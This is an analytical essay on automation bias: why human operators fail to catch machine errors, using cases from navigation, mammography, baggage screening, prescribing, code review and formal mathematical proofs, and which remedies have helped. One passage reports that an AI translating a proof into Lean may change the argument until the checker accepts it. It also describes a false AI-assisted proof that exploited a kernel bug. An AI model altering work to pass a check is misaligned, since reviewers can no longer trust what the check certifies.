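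Despite this, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one, known as reverts, declined slightly. The obvious reading is that quality held up. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a defect and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it:

reverted share = share defective × share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects undone

The share of changes that developers revert can stay the same even if the share that is defective doubles. If 4% of changes are defective, and developers notice half of the defects and undo half of those they notice, they revert 1% of all changes. If 8% are defective but developers notice only a quarter of the defects, and still undo half of those, they also revert 1%. The second case could happen when fewer people read the code.

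The steady rate is good evidence against a large rise in conspicuous failures, such as crashes, which customers will notice whether or not anyone read the code. It is much weaker evidence about security holes, rare miscalculations or code that will be hard to modify in two years. He and colleagues also found no sign that AI-written changes led to extra bug fixes by the same author within two weeks, but that measure can miss the same problems. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out some loss of quality. Even if the defect rate did not change, three times as many changes would produce about three times as many defects.

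Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing, and the share of changes they covered rose from about 19% to 84%. They are an independent check only if they do not share the weaknesses of the AI that wrote the code, and researchers have only begun to evaluate them. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so the balance between writing and reviewing may differ elsewhere.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

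On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of code, with no paper. Reading the code at one line a second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years. The next day, mathematicians confirmed that the proof was correct.

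They could do so because the code was in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called a kernel checks the proof and rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. Persuasiveness does not help a wrong argument pass this check, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

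*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and not another, and that the kernels accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra assumption hidden in the code could have made a false theorem provable.

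A kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what people intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the statement that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, since it may have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed that it did.

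The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis took little work to check, and experts had already vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, 16 months before the proof appeared. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Other theorems require people to read much more. According to Xena, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones.

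Lean's kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 a programmer published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed an outdated version of a second, independently written kernel because that version had an unrelated bug. A second kernel is still a strong check, since a false proof has to exploit a different flaw in each, but someone searching for flaws may find both.

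Lean's developers have since added a kernel with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that a bug in the software that compiles and runs this kernel could still cause an error. A second version, written in another programming language, guards against such bugs. Alpöge's proof passed both versions, the official kernel and several other kernels.

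A theorem can be formally proved even if the written argument for it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a proof checker, it may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

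Alpöge's proof had no written argument to compare it with, and mathematicians are still working one out. A shortened version of the code followed on November 25. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Readers must check its explanations in the usual way, even though the theorem is no longer in doubt.

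## What the cases share and where they differ

Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof step even if nobody suspects an error. In the other cases, a machine error could reach the final decision unless a person noticed it. The table compares those cases. In its last column, "both" means omission and commission errors.

| Case | What was unclear | Best checks | Independent? | Cost of checking | Feedback on errors | Main errors |
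|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | Whether the GPS receiver still had satellites | Loran-C, depth sounder, lookouts | Yes | Seconds to minutes | None until the grounding | Both |
| False satellite positions | Whether positions and warnings were real | Landmarks, radar, ground beacons | Yes, if free of GPS data | Minutes, with no check in some places | Quick for large jumps, late for small ones | Commission, plus doubt about real warnings |
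| Simulated flight | Which messages were wrong | Gauges and map | Yes | A glance | On practice trials | Both |
| Electronic prescribing | Which alerts were wrong or missing | Drug reference | Yes | About a minute of reading | No real patient outcomes | Both |
| Breast screening | Whether an unmarked image was clear | Second reader, another kind of scan | Partly | An expert's time or a further test | Up to years for missed cancers | Omission |
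| Baggage screening | Whether a shapeless object was explosive | Search of the bag | Largely | Staff time and delay | Rare for missed bombs, except in tests | Omission, plus rejected correct alarms |
| Medical answers from language models | Whether a convincing answer was right | Sources the model did not choose, further tests | Yes | Time and expertise | Late or none | Commission |
| AI-written code | Whether it had hidden defects | Human review, testing | Largely | Scarce reviewers' time | Quick for crashes, slow for subtle faults | Not measured |

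Most of these operators had an independent check, so the lack of one explains only some of the errors. The effort of checking does not fully explain the rest. Students in the flight experiment could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge, but they still followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Physicians had to read CORA's sources to check it, and they gave up their own right answer in 35% of the decisions where CORA was wrong. The tasks were too different to rank the two groups, but the students' results show that operators can make many errors even when checking is easy.

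In nearly every case, a wrong output looked like a right one, so it gave the operator no reason to check. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver displayed dead-reckoned coordinates in the same numerical format as satellite positions. A cancer that the prompting tool misses is unmarked, like most of the healthy tissue around it.

The type of error depends largely on what the machine usually does. Aids that are mostly silent, such as explosives detectors, tend to produce omission errors, while a language model that answers every question produces commission errors. Omissions are often harder to catch because silence gives the operator nothing specific to check. The medical students looked up falsely flagged medicines about three times as often as dangerous ones the system had failed to flag.

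### How an aid can lead operators to miss more

In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues mapped the ways an alerting tool can make its user miss more targets. The map covers only omission errors and ends in three direct causes: the operator searches less, treats the tool's marks as a diagnosis, or demands stronger evidence before acting. Other causes, such as false prompts, time pressure and trust, lead to these three. The researchers describe the map as incomplete and its direct causes as conjectures, but most of its paths have some support from at least one case.

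The prescribing experiment has the clearest evidence of reduced search, because the system recorded which pages the students read. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that operators can start searching less for a sensible reason. If a tool marks nearly every target and many harmless things, unmarked areas are unlikely to contain a target, so operators learn to look less carefully there.

British mammogram readers used a detection tool's prompts as a diagnosis, although its makers intended them only to draw attention. According to Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, the tool's label warned that a missing mark should not dissuade a reader from investigating a finding. But readers rated many spots as more suspicious when the tool had marked them, including spots they had already considered without it.

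A raised threshold is harder to observe. A reader working alone might recall a woman with a doubtful spot to be safe. With the tool, the same reader can provisionally pass her, knowing that a prompt may still appear. If the spot is cancer and the tool misses it, the provisional decision stands and the cancer goes undetected. The reader has still followed the label, because no missing prompt changed a decision to recall. Limited capacity can also raise the threshold. A screening program can recall only so many women, so readers who recall more of them because of prompts may have to become stricter about the rest.

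In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the radiologists' measured threshold rose from −0.22 to 0.20 when they had AI. It would also have risen if they had decided to recall a woman and then changed their minds after seeing a low AI score. Only a record of their provisional decisions could show whether they had raised their threshold or used the AI's score as a diagnosis.

False prompts can do harm even when the operator rejects them, because each one takes time and attention. Operators may also disbelieve a correct prompt that appears among obviously false ones. Baggage screeners found fewer knives when some of the detector's false alarms appeared on images that contained another weapon. In an experiment by Zheng and others, which Alberdi and colleagues cite, seven radiologists read mammograms without prompts and with four sets of prompts that differed in accuracy. Less accurate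 prompts led the radiologists to miss more cancers in unmarked areas. Overload could explain this, but the radiologists may instead have been too ready to assume that an area without a prompt had no cancer.

The last path is shared responsibility. People often make less effort in a group than alone, and Alberdi and colleagues think a tool can have the same effect by being there. In the flight experiment, Skitka found that the students' sense of being relieved of responsibility correlated with omission errors at 0.44 and with commission errors at 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Since the students reported this feeling only afterward, some may have been explaining errors they had already noticed.

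Several of these paths can operate at once. A screener who misses a bomb that the automation did not mark may have searched less, demanded more evidence or grown tired of false alarms, and the miss looks the same in the results whatever the reason.

### Relying on a tool without trusting it

Some studies have found that people who trust a tool use it more, but Alberdi and colleagues found that readers could distrust the prompting tool and still let it influence them. They argue that uncertainty makes people rely on a tool more than they normally would, especially when they have no better source of information. Their evidence comes from the cancers that were hardest to detect.

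Students in the flight experiment could settle a doubt by checking a reliable gauge, but mammogram readers had no such check. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers who could not decide about a spot used whatever evidence they had, including the tool's prompts.

Even a poor tool can decide a borderline case for a reader who knows that it is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool marks 60% of cancers and 40% of harmless spots. It therefore leaves 40% of cancers and 60% of harmless spots unmarked, and a missing mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.4 / 0.6, or about two-thirds. A reader who recalls women whenever the chance of cancer is above 5% would respond as follows:

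- **A clearly suspicious spot.** The chance of cancer falls from 50% to 40%, and the reader still recalls the woman.
- **A doubtful spot.** The chance falls from 6% to about 4%, and the reader passes her.

The reader gives the tool the same small weight in both cases, but that weight changes the decision only in the second. Distrust of the tool may therefore protect people much more when they are fairly sure than when they are not.

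The reasoning fails if the tool is worse on difficult cases. In the British trial, the tool correctly marked about four in five of the easier cancers but only about a quarter of the harder ones. If it also marked a quarter of the harmless spots that resemble the harder cancers, a missing mark would not help readers tell the two apart, even though these are the cases where they would rely on the tool most.

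The evidence for this path is suggestive but indirect, because nobody measured how much each reader trusted the tool on each film. Baggage screening offers some support, since screeners' trust in the detector did not significantly predict how often they accepted its alarms. Errors can therefore propagate without the kind of faith in a machine seen in the *Royal Majesty* case. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…* suggests a threshold of roughly 75% reliability, below which people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

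People can also use tools they distrust in order to protect themselves. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict behavior. They preferred to use the tools anyway because using them reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Better evidence about a defendant would help an uncertain judge, but it would not change the incentives of a judge who uses the tool for self-protection.

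### What operators learn from experience

Alberdi and colleagues consider it too optimistic to expect operators to learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. Operators learn from experience that a tool can fail, but also that it is usually right. And they are most likely to notice its failures on cases they can judge well without it, where they need it least.

Suppose an aid misses 100 easy targets and 100 hard ones, and the operator catches 90 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones. Easy targets make up 82% of the 110 misses the operator knows about, so the operator concludes that the aid is mainly bad at easy targets, although it missed just as many hard ones.

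Now suppose the aid gets worse and misses 200 hard targets, so that its total misses rise by half, from 200 to 300. If the operator still catches one in five of the hard targets, the misses the operator knows about rise only from 110 to 130, or 18%, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Without feedback on individual outputs, the operator cannot learn where the aid fails or reliably notice that it has become worse.

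The *Royal Majesty*'s officers learned the wrong lesson in much the same way, from GPS failures that were easy to notice. Even after years at sea, they could not have learned what a silent failure looked like if they had never knowingly seen one.

Professional skill does not reliably solve the problem either. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. But Jovchevski and colleagues note that in one of Mosier's studies, the more experienced pilots made more omission errors. Alberdi and colleagues cite a similar result for spelling and grammar checkers, whose misses did more harm to skilled writers than to less skilled ones. Skilled people make more correct decisions on their own, so the software can lead them into more errors even if they trust it no more than others do.

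### Bias or reasonable reliance

Researchers disagree about how much of this is the operator's fault. Skitka and Mosier describe a bias in which people use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 experiment in which Mosier and others simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so even though their instruments contradicted it. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

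The psychologist Neville Moray objects to explaining such errors as complacency, because the problem often lies in the tool. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". Wickens and Dixon argue that operators knowingly depend on imperfect aids to save attention for other work. Meyer's terms, reliance and compliance, fit both positions because they describe what operators do without implying that it is a fault.

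A missed signal does not prove complacency. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, some critics say an observer would have to show that the operator looked at an instrument less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is hard to define. In the flight experiment, students with the aid caught 59% of unannounced events. A gauge stayed in its red zone for ten seconds, so a student who glanced at it every 17 seconds would catch the same share of these warnings. Whether 17 seconds is too long depends on what the student gains by looking elsewhere.

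*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to calculate an optimal monitoring rate for a similar flight task. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, they found that people with consistently reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time. The researchers consider this inconsistent with complacency.

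Skitka's own experiment gives little support to the attention-saving argument. If the students had ignored the gauges to save attention, they should have gained something elsewhere, but those with the aid did not steer significantly better or find the work easier. The aid did help them respond to the events it correctly announced, but they could have kept most of that benefit while still glancing at the gauges.

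#### Failing to look and looking without effect

Skitka also tested whether people prefer machines even when they have all the evidence. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer recommended shutting down one engine while its gauges indicated the other. They made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer or −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, and students usually chose the more reliable source. A similar test about a car, with 69 other students, averaged −0.01.

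Skitka concludes that commission errors in the flight experiments came from a failure to check, because students showed no general preference for the computer once they had both recommendations. This is reasonable evidence against an automatic preference for machines. But the students only had to read two percentages on a page, which is much easier than noticing a gauge while steering, and they did not have to decide whether to look.

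Jovchevski and colleagues call a failure to check "weak" automation bias. In the "strong" form, people see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Their main example is an experiment by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment, which improved 29 estimates and worsened 38.

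Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust in an AI is appropriate depends on what the system can actually do, not on how confident the expert is. This is their answer to the objection that an expert who is unsure of an estimate may be right to defer to a good AI. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI's data underrepresents gig workers but still accepts its high-risk rating of an applicant with irregular income. The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the rating. The pathology result is less convincing, because a bad outcome does not prove that deferring was unreasonable when the expert decided, and a difference of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

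A trust game by Klingbeil and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, is stronger evidence. Among players who had first judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, only 6% of the control group chose to cooperate themselves, compared with 44% of those whom an AI had advised to cooperate. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Players therefore gave the AI's advice extra weight because it came from a machine, which is reasonable only if they had grounds to think an AI would judge the partner better than an expert.

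#### What would separate the two views

If reliance is reasonable, operators should check more when errors become more common or more harmful, and when checking becomes easier. The effort they save by not checking should also improve their performance on something else. If operators are biased towards the machine, they will follow it even when checking takes almost no effort, or accept advice from it that they would reject from an equally reliable person. If the tool is mainly at fault, most operators should make the same error, and a clearer display should prevent much of it. A good test would involve varying these conditions separately, recording where operators looked, and asking them how reliable they had thought the tool was.

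Outcomes alone may not be enough to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately, especially when nobody learns the right answer. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose judging the person's reasoning instead. They criticize a common standard that people should follow an AI about as often as it is right, so that they would accept about 80% of the answers from an AI that is 80% accurate. This helps only if the person can tell which answers to reject. On yes-or-no questions, someone who rejected 20% of the answers at random would be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 80% for someone who always followed the AI.

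Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging evidence for it. For example, an operator might assume that an alarm from a detector with an 86% hit rate is 86% likely to be correct, even when real threats are rare. The baggage screeners in the 2020 experiment accepted 28% of that detector's alarms, and about 30% of the alarms were correct, so the screeners did not make this mistake. Base-rate neglect may still explain errors by people with less practice.

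The flight experiment fits the bias account best, because checking took little effort and skipping it brought the students no clear benefit elsewhere. The prescribing experiment fits it less well because, although the students had no time limit, they needed some knowledge to use the reference.

The physicians who used CORA are better described as relying on it reasonably. They abandoned 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, but gained roughly 110 when it was right. Even so, reliance that is reasonable on average can harm particular people. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a medical aid could reduce the average patient's risk while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

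The hidden mode change on the *Royal Majesty* is the best example of a fault in the tool, since every officer missed the same small letters. That fault does not excuse the second officer for reporting a buoy he had not seen. The dispute over the British mammogram readers remains open. They had no reliable source to consult, so it is hard to fault them for neglecting one, but some may have given the absence of a prompt more weight than the tool's performance on difficult cancers justified.

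## Design changes and how well they work

Operators let a machine's error through when they get no sign that anything is wrong, accept the output without a proper check, or work under rules that discourage checking. Designers and employers have tried to address each of these causes. Most remedies tested so far reduce one kind of error but leave another about as common as before. Some, such as telling people to verify the machine's output, have had no measurable effect.

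### Showing what the machine is doing

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers went 33 hours without noticing that their GPS receiver had lost its satellite signals. The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, but nobody had set up the autopilot to compare the two. The NTSB concluded that a comparison with an alarm might have prevented the accident. In April 1997 it recommended that STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, design bridge systems that compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when a receiver's accuracy or mode changes.

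A comparison alarm works even if the failed receiver gives no warning, but it is hard to choose how large a difference should trigger it. The two receivers normally differed by up to about a mile near Bermuda, so a limit of 500 meters would have set off false alarms there. A limit of 2 miles would have avoided most of them. Since the error grew by about half a mile an hour, an alarm with this limit would have sounded two to six hours after the cable failed, more than a day before the grounding. This estimate assumes that Loran-C worked along the whole route. The alarm shows that one receiver is wrong but not which one. It also requires independent receivers, because two GPS receivers on the same ship would show the same spoofed position.

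The NTSB also asked STN Atlas to recommend a failure modes and effects analysis of every finished installation, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out how the rest of the system would respond. The NTSB thought this analysis would probably have shown that the autopilot needed to read the "invalid" code, and that the GPS receiver should not have had the inputs it used for dead reckoning. Removing those inputs would have been cheap. Without them, the receiver could not have produced plausible positions after it lost the satellites, and the autopilot would probably have alerted the crew. But installations differ from ship to ship, so each needs its own analysis.

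A clear warning doesn't help if the operator doesn't act on it. In 2023 the *Marco Polo*'s crew acknowledged repeated GPS alarms but kept following an incorrect chart. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a similar problem with cars. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made such alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored their responsibilities. Suspension at least gives drivers a reason not to dismiss the alerts. It was unclear whether the update worked, and in April 2024 US regulators opened an investigation that covered it.

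### Changing when and how advice appears

An operator who decides before seeing the machine's advice can compare the two answers, and any disagreement is a reason to look again. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen that compared several ways of giving people AI advice. People performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice.

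Having operators decide before they see the automation's advice does not always stop them from giving up a right answer. Physicians who used CORA answered first, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that it contradicted. The procedure also saves no time, since the operator does the whole task and then reads the advice. A mammogram reader who knows that prompts will follow may be less careful in the first reading.

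Another design shows the machine's findings only when the operator asks about a particular spot. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* tested this with nine readers and 120 cases, 40 of which contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. When a reader clicked on a suspicious area, the workstation showed whether the tool had marked it and the tool's rating of how likely it was to be cancer. Marks elsewhere stayed hidden, so false prompts could not distract the reader. The researchers also calculated the effect of using a formula to average each reader's score with the tool's.

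| Average sensitivity at false-positive rates below 10% | Without the tool | With the interactive tool | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four screening radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall improvement was statistically significant, and reading time hardly changed (85 seconds per case without the tool and 86 with it). The tool never pointed out new spots, so the improvement must have come from better judgments about spots the readers had already noticed. But the four radiologists, who would use such a tool at work, gained much less than the other readers, and one did worse with it. The radiologists might have done better still by letting the formula combine the scores, although four people are too few to be sure.

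The interactive tool cannot help with a cancer that the reader never notices. On average, the readers neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the 41 cancerous regions that the tool had marked. When the tool misses a cancer, a reader who clicks on the right spot and sees no mark may be falsely reassured. The tool missed 7 of the 40 cancers, which is too few to show how often readers are reassured in this way.

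#### Confidence values and abstaining

A confidence value could help the operator decide which outputs to check. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that reflected the model's confidence helped people spot likely errors but did not help them correct those errors. Confidence values are also of little help when an aid misses a target completely, because there is no finding to attach a value to.

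A machine that abstains gives no advice at all when its confidence is low, so the operator knows to work alone. This helps only if the machine abstains mostly on cases it would have got wrong. The invented operator from the first section misses 12% of targets when the aid is right, 45% when it is wrong and 20% without it. If the aid errs on 100 of 1,000 targets, the team misses 153. Now suppose that the aid abstains on 200 targets, including 70 of the 100 it would have got wrong:

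0.12 × 770 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.20 × 200 = 146

The number of targets missed when the aid's output is wrong falls from 45 to about 14, but the operator loses correct help on 130 others, so the team misses only 7 fewer targets overall. If the aid abstained at random, the 200 targets on which it abstained would include only about 20 of its errors, and the team would miss 162 targets. The team would break even if the 200 included about half of the aid's errors. Even these estimates are optimistic, because cases that are difficult for a machine are often difficult for people too.

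An aid that abstains also requires an operator who can still do the job. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave students a simulated spacecraft life-support system and an aid that diagnosed its faults. For some students, the aid also carried out the repair procedure once they approved it. After two hours with the aid, these students had to work without it and were slightly worse at keeping the system stable than at the start. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves improved with practice.

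Giving information without a recommendation might limit the harm from wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with simulated icing. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do about it. When the information was wrong, pilots performed worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the one that gave recommendations. But in Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, between 36% and 50% of students followed a wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between aids that only diagnosed the fault and aids that did more. Each group had only 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

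### Preparing the operator

Operators can practice with an aid that fails, so that they learn what a failure looks like. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this training with a warning alone. They used an earlier version of the life-support simulation with 23 engineering students, whose aid sounded an alarm and gave a diagnosis when a fault occurred. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. About half also saw it miss two of ten faults during training. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, later missed two, and misdiagnosed the last one.

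| Result in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had practiced with missed alarms made far fewer omission errors at the first missed alarm after training, though they made about a third more checks while the aid was silent. Those who had only been warned nearly caught up after one real failure. The practice did not reduce commission errors. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who had practiced with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Students seem to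 have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, so training should include failures of both.

Manzey and colleagues tested whether seeing an automated aid fail has a lasting effect on how people use it. Half of 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave all the students a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The students' trust recovered over roughly 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to check nearly all the readings they needed. This is encouraging, although the longest sessions lasted about two hours and an operator at work might go months without seeing a failure.

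The same research shows that making people look at the evidence isn't enough. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of 14 students without an aid got it right. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading, so the others had probably looked without taking in what they saw. A system that required operators to open the evidence before accepting advice would not have prevented those 11 errors.

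*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments support the view that neither can eliminate it, but they also show that the right practice can make some errors much rarer.

#### Instructions and accountability

Instructions have worked less well than practice. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, one group learned that they could check the aid's messages, another learned that they must check them, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the third group's result was a significant improvement, and no group missed significantly fewer unannounced events than the others. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every message. This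 label did not show which messages were wrong, and it had no effect.

Holding operators accountable for their performance has had mixed results. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer of these errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it did not significantly change their performance, perhaps because pilots know that mistakes can kill people whether or not an experimenter holds them accountable. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but this may only mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more. Accountability can also make operators less willing to overrule a machine if they expect more blame for overruling it than for following it.

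#### Warnings and error statistics

Warnings about a particular tool seem to work only when they are strong. In experiments published in 2023, people with no medical training searched mammograms with a detection tool that was sometimes wrong. A mild warning that the tool could lead them to miss cancers made no difference. A stronger warning, which also told them to ignore the tool's marks, reduced both missed cancers and false alarms when the tool was wrong, and they still benefited from the tool when it was right. But when only one image in ten showed cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. Cancer is far rarer than that in real screening, so even a strong warning may do little to prevent missed cancers there.

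Giving operators precise error rates does not ensure that they interpret a tool's results correctly. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked 28 radiologists to estimate the chance of cancer in mammograms they could not see. The radiologists knew whether the tool had rated each mammogram positive, how often it was right about women with and without cancer, and how common cancer was. They overestimated the chance of cancer whether the tool's result was positive or negative. Base-rate neglect did not fully explain their mistakes.

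Branch and colleagues call for output that is easier to interpret and for training in how to evaluate it. A tool could display the chance of cancer so that the reader doesn't have to calculate it. But the average chance for all unmarked mammograms would be far too low for one on which the reader has already seen a suspicious spot.

### Explaining the advice

Designers can add explanations of a machine's answers to help operators notice when its reasoning is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with a total of 19,774 participants and found that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals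 who know little about AI.

One reason may be that an explanation is another output from the same machine. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people saw either misleading or truthful explanations of the same biased model. Those who saw the misleading explanations trusted the model almost ten times as much as those who saw the truthful ones.

The kind of explanation also affects how often people notice errors, and people do not always prefer the kind that helps them. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants whether the fat content of meals in photographs was above a certain level. A simulated AI gave its answer with one of two explanations: a list of the ingredients it had recognized, or photographs of similar meals whose fat content it knew. Participants noticed the AI's errors more often when they saw the similar meals, but they preferred the lists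 and trusted them more.

The result also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, participants had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and they trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. Researchers often test explanations with such prediction tasks because they show whether people understand the system. But the tasks force people to pay attention to the explanation, which a busy operator may not read at all.

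Romeo and Conti conclude that the most promising approach is to involve users more, with explanations that encourage them to verify the answer independently. They base this on evidence that people who put more effort into checking accept fewer wrong recommendations. Their conclusion is plausible, but their review left out conference papers, in which computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations. Also, people may check more because they already suspect an error.

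The later trial, in which physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, suggests a different approach. Its traffic lights and ratings improved the physicians' scores in a test with planted errors. They showed which answers to doubt, which an explanation from ChatGPT itself may not do, and they took little effort to read.

### Changing the organization

An operator's employer decides how much time and authority the operator has to question a machine. Kahn and colleagues compare two American missile defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and have similar modes, from manual identification to firing automatically unless a person intervenes. The Army and Navy have used the systems very differently.

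| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred use | Automatic mode by default, according to 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help to identify each target |
| Training | Critics said it stressed rote drills over judgment | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment could fail |
| Fatal error | Misidentified coalition aircraft in 2003, killing three people | The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 |
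| What went wrong | The system misidentified aircraft and operators did not correct it | The system was right and the crew misread the information |

In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person approved the attack. Requiring human approval did not prevent these attacks because the operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system. These were propagated errors if the operators would have identified the aircraft correctly without the system.

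The *Vincennes* disaster was the opposite kind of team error. Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of a possible attack, reported a descending military one. If they had relied more on Aegis, the passengers might have survived.

This comparison shows that neither policy is safe in all circumstances, but not which is safer. Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for either system. The Army also had a reason to prefer automatic operation, since crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. The Navy manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

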